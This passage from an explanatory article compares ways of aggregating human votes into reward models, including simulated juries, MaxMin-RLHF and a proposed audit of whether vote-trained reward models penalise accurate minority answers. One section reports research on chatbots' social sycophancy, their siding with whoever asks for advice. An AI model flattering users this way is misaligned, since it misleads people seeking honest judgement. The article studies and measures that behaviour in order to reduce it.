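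They trained it on toxicity ratings from 17,280 people, on a scale of 0 to 4. Venire's builders later used the same data to simulate panels. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that used annotators' groups but not their individual rating habits had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling annotators individually.

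Eighteen moderators then designed juries for their own communities. The share of non-White members on these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the juries changed 14% of the classifications. There was no outside standard for judging whether the new classifications were better.

In the example, a jury of 12 could pick any of the three answers:

| Seats for the smaller group | Average value of A | Average value of B | Average value of C | Answer chosen |
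|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.60 | A |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | C |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.60 | B |

A developer who already knew that B was true could choose a jury that agreed, but wouldn't need one. Juries are more useful when the developer doesn't know the answer but has good reason to trust certain people, such as security engineers on a question about encryption.

Two papers from 2026 extend the idea to training language models. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* builds a reward model for each annotator by mixing a small set of shared reward functions in different proportions, then draws a jury from these personal models. Its implementation is still a proof of concept.

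*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a jury of simulated people to stop chatbots from siding with whoever asks for advice. Given a description of a personal conflict, the model lists the other people affected, drafts several replies and predicts which replies each person would veto. Training then favours replies with no predicted vetoes.

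They tested the method on posts from r/AmITheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly. When Reddit judged the poster to be in the wrong, the share of replies siding with the poster fell from 75.0% to 34.1%. The researchers took Reddit's verdict from the top-rated comment, so this test measures agreement with a vote. The vetoes can also protect mistaken objections. If each group in the example vetoed every answer it valued below 0.5, only C would remain, regardless of which answer was true.

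### Raising the worst-off group's reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a language model to maximise the reward of whichever group it currently serves worst:

1. The developer starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. The developer retrains each model on its own annotators and repeats the process until the groups settle.
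2. During training of the language model, the developer calculates which group's reward model gives its answers the lowest average score.
3. The developer adjusts the language model to raise that score, with the usual penalty for departing from the starting model, then checks again which group is worst off.

In the three-answer example, A and B each give one group 0, while C gives both groups 0.6. Alternating between A and B would give each group only 0.5 on average, so this method picks C.

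To show why a single reward model is not enough, Chakraborty and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on choices from two groups of users, simulated by GPT-4, and varied the groups' relative sizes.

| Larger group to smaller group | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

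When the larger group was only twice the size of the smaller one, the reward model predicted the smaller group's choices no better than a coin toss. "Accuracy" here means how well the model predicts a group's choices, not whether those choices are correct.

They then compared trained language models with the same model before training. Judged by the smaller group's preferences, the MaxMin model won between 56% and 60% of comparisons in three tests, while models with ordinary training on the 10-to-1 data won 45% or 46%. The MaxMin model also did slightly better by the larger group's preferences. But GPT-4 also judged the comparisons, and there were only 50 test prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain. Real voters are also unlikely to fall so neatly into two groups.

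Organised voters could exploit this method if the developer's software identified them as a separate group. Suppose a bloc of 1% joins the vote and values a fourth answer, D, at 0.3 and every other answer at 0, while everyone else also values D at 0.3. The method now picks D, although 99% of voters value C twice as much as D, because it considers only the lowest reward any group gives each answer, regardless of the group's size.

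It is also hard to tell which group is worst off. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns only the gaps between scores, so adding 5 points to all of one group's scores would not change its predictions. But the added points could make a different group look worst off, which would redirect the training. *MPO* (2025), a later method, mixes language models already trained on different preferences, partly because MaxMin-RLHF has practical limitations.

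### When the minority is right

Suppose B is true, A is false and C hedges between them. If the question is whether a video shows election fraud, C might say that accounts of the video differ.

| Method | Answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Average value, or ordinary training on comparisons | A |
| Separate communities, each named in training | A for the larger group, B for the smaller |
| 1st percentile of predicted scores | C |
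| Jury of 12 | A, B or C, depending on the seats |
| Worst-off group's reward | C |

Raising the worst-off group's reward respects the minority's preferences in that its members no longer get an answer they value at 0, but this method still doesn't choose the accurate answer. Each method would make the same choice it makes now if A were true instead.

Respecting minority preferences and protecting accurate minority claims are different aims. Protecting accurate claims requires evidence from outside the votes, such as an official record, a working program or people's predictions of how others will answer. The surprisingly popular method uses these predictions.

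The two aims can conflict. Suppose a fact-checker scores B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0, and the developer takes a weighted average of this score and a score from the votes. If the voting score is the average value, B wins once the fact-checker's weight exceeds 37.5%. If the voting score is the worst-off group's value, the weight has to exceed 54.5%, because A's supporters value B at 0. A rule that protects every group from answers it dislikes also makes it harder to correct any group's mistakes. Bridging-based ranking has a similar problem.

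If the question is a matter of taste, such as whether coffee is better than tea, C may be the best answer. But a preference dataset usually mixes such questions with factual ones, without labels to tell them apart.

### How to audit a reward model

A developer can check whether a trained reward model penalises accurate minority views in four steps:

1. Collect questions with verified answers that most voters get wrong.
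2. For each question, write the true answer and the popular wrong answer in the same tone and at the same length.
3. Have the reward model score both answers, and record how often the true one scores lower and by how much.
4. Repeat this with questions that most voters get right.

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions mostly about common misconceptions, could supply some of the questions. But *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or outdated, so the developer would need to check them. The developer would also need to confirm that most voters get each question wrong. For a model trained on Stack Overflow, threads in which an insecure answer outscored a secure one would be better, because the votes already show what the majority preferred.

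Matching the style matters because reward models are easily swayed by it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that features such as length and formatting had a correlation of +0.36 with reward models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat guessing when style favoured the wrong answer. An audit could copy RM-Bench's design, which *AdaJudge* (2026) describes. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer in each of three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing every correct answer with every incorrect one gives nine results per prompt.

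The audit questions should also be politically balanced. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that reward models usually scored left-leaning statements higher, even after training on datasets meant to teach truthfulness. If most of the true answers in an audit favored one party, the result could reflect this bias rather than the influence of votes.

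A high error rate alone wouldn't show that the votes were to blame, since the model may have absorbed the misconception from its original training text. The developer could train a second reward model from the same starting point, using answers that experts had checked. Suppose the true answer scored lower this often:

| | Trained on votes | Trained on checked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most voters are wrong | 160 of 400 (40%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
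| Most voters are right | 40 of 400 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

These invented results would suggest that training on votes added about 15 percentage points to the error rate, but only where the majority was wrong. An ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal this, because voters would get most of its questions right.

Nobody seems to have published such an audit of a vote-trained reward model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), mostly at Alibaba's Qwen team, came closest in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models on about 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange votes, then tested whether the models scored correct answers above incorrect ones and could detect factual errors inserted into answers.

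Models of every size became better at detecting flawed answers, including those with inserted errors, as they trained on more votes. The largest model also improved on questions about mathematics, code and general knowledge, while the smallest did not. In a smaller comparison of forums, with 800,000 pairs from each, a model trained on Stack Exchange votes scored 72.5% on RM-Bench, compared with 60.7% for Reddit and 60.9% for Quora.

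Votes can therefore teach a reward model to prefer accurate answers. But the wrong answers in these tests were not chosen for being widely believed, so voters might also have rejected many of them. Wang and colleagues also added the model to their team's training process, so Anthropic is not the only major developer to have used forum votes.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) also tests whether reward models score accurate answers higher, but its labels come from two language models that had to agree on which answer was accurate. Both models could repeat the same popular misconception.

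A vote-trained model will not necessarily fail the audit. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that in three preference datasets, the answers people chose agreed with users only slightly more than the ones they rejected, although many people have blamed human feedback for teaching chatbots to agree with users. The effect was concentrated in certain combinations of claims, users and instructions to annotators. A bias against accurate minority views could be just as uneven, so the audit should report results by subject as well as overall.

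SteamSHP, a publicly available reward model trained on SHP's Reddit votes, would be a good one to test first. Researchers still use it to judge other models. For example, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses it to measure the quality of answers to questions from four subreddits, including r/AskEngineers.
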